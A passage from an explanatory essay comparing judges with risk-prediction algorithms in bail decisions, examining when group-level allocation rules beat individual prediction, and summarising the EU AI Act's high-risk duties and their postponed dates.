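In one study, judges in New Jersey predicted whether each of 960 defendants would reoffend. The correlation between their predictions and the outcomes 20 years later was only about 0.2. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a pretrial release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

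Judges also seem to hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. Among defendants judges were barely willing to release, Black defendants were less likely than White defendants to be rearrested. If police arrest Black people more readily, this comparison understates how much stricter that standard is.

Comparing judges and algorithms fairly is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. A 2018 study of bail in New York by Jon Kleinberg, with Ludwig, Mullainathan and others, addressed this by using differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers let the algorithm jail the ten it considers riskiest among the 90, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. Every outcome they need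 is on record because the algorithm only removes people from a group that judges had released. Comparisons like this showed that the algorithm predicted risk much more accurately than judges did.

Bail is an unusually good case for an algorithm. New York law told judges to consider one risk, that the defendant would fail to appear in court, and courts record that outcome directly. The Kleinberg study found that its algorithm also did better than judges on arrests for new crimes and on violence. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that a prediction of reoffending is much less useful for sentencing, where judges also consider remorse, blame and what punishment is deserved.

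Ludwig and Mullainathan also describe a release tool that one of their research centres helped to build for New York City. The old tool recommended releasing 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants. The new tool, introduced in November 2019, recommended releasing 83.9% and 83.5%. Much of the overall rise came from the city changing the threshold, so the narrower gap is better evidence that developers can correct an algorithm once they can inspect it. Judges, who made the final decisions, released White defendants at a rate three percentage points higher than Black defendants.

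This reply depends on access to the algorithm. An outsider can test a model on thousands of invented cases, which nobody can do with a judge, but only if the owner allows it. Houston's teachers and many American defendants had no such access. Both sides want evidence before a system goes into use, but Wang and colleagues expect most systems to fail the test, whereas Ludwig and Mullainathan expect well-built ones to pass.

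### When a simpler rule does better

Even an accurate prediction may not be worth its cost. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways of sharing out a limited budget. One is to pay for a model and help the individuals with the lowest predicted welfare. The other is to use averages to find the worst-off districts, schools or hospitals and help people there.

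In a simple version of their model, the second rule helps everyone in the chosen districts. Let ρ be the overall share of people who are already doing well, B the budget, and C the cost of helping everybody. The districts are evenly spread, and g measures the inequality between them, from 0 to 1. As a share of the most good the budget could do, the district rule achieves at least about

1 − ρ + gρ(1 − B/C).

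Choosing districts at random would guarantee the first part, 1 − ρ. The rest comes from inequality, which makes a person's district a good guide to need. If the model costs p, even perfect predictions can achieve at most 1 − p/B. Suppose 40% of people are doing well and the model uses a fifth of the budget.

| Share of people the budget could cover | Inequality between districts (g) | District rule, at least | Individual prediction, at most |
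|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 92% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 78% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 67% | 80% |

The district rule is certain to do better than prediction in the first row, but a good enough prediction might do better in the other two. In the full analysis, prediction outperforms the simpler rule only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

Shirali and colleagues also applied the model to census data on American schoolchildren. The district rule did better in eight school districts around Los Angeles and in another group in New York State, while individual prediction did better in Utah, where districts are more alike. These simulations use household income as a proxy for welfare and assume that prediction takes 20% of the budget. The Los Angeles simulation also assumes that local staff could exclude the best-off 30% of children almost without error. Staff would therefore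 do much of the work of picking out individuals, but the simulation leaves out their mistakes.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) extended the model to systems that must protect people's privacy. It found that group-level rules do better when budgets are small, data are expensive, average welfare is low, inequality is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. The strength of the privacy protection made little difference to which rule was best.

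These results concern aid such as tutoring or cash, where a mistake mostly wastes money or leaves out a poor child in a rich district. They don't justify judging individuals by their group's record, which England's exam algorithm did in 2020.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union allows most predictive systems in education and employment, but makes the companies that supply them responsible for much of the justification. Its AI Act classes many of these systems as high-risk, including those that decide admissions, mark pupils' work, filter job applications or inform decisions about promotion and dismissal. The act can therefore cover an essay-scoring engine, which Wang and colleagues' definition excludes.

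Suppliers of high-risk systems must state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure, which should make it harder to use a proxy without defending it. They must also check the data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act mentions the danger that overseers will rely too heavily on a system's output, as some of the Greek teachers did when they thought a mark came from an algorithm.

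These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The act's ban on most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school has applied since February 2025.

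Until December 2027, a company can sell a résumé filter or an essay-scoring engine in the EU without meeting the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, although data-protection and discrimination laws still apply. After that, the act still will not require the company to show that its system makes better decisions than the people or the simple rule it replaces.
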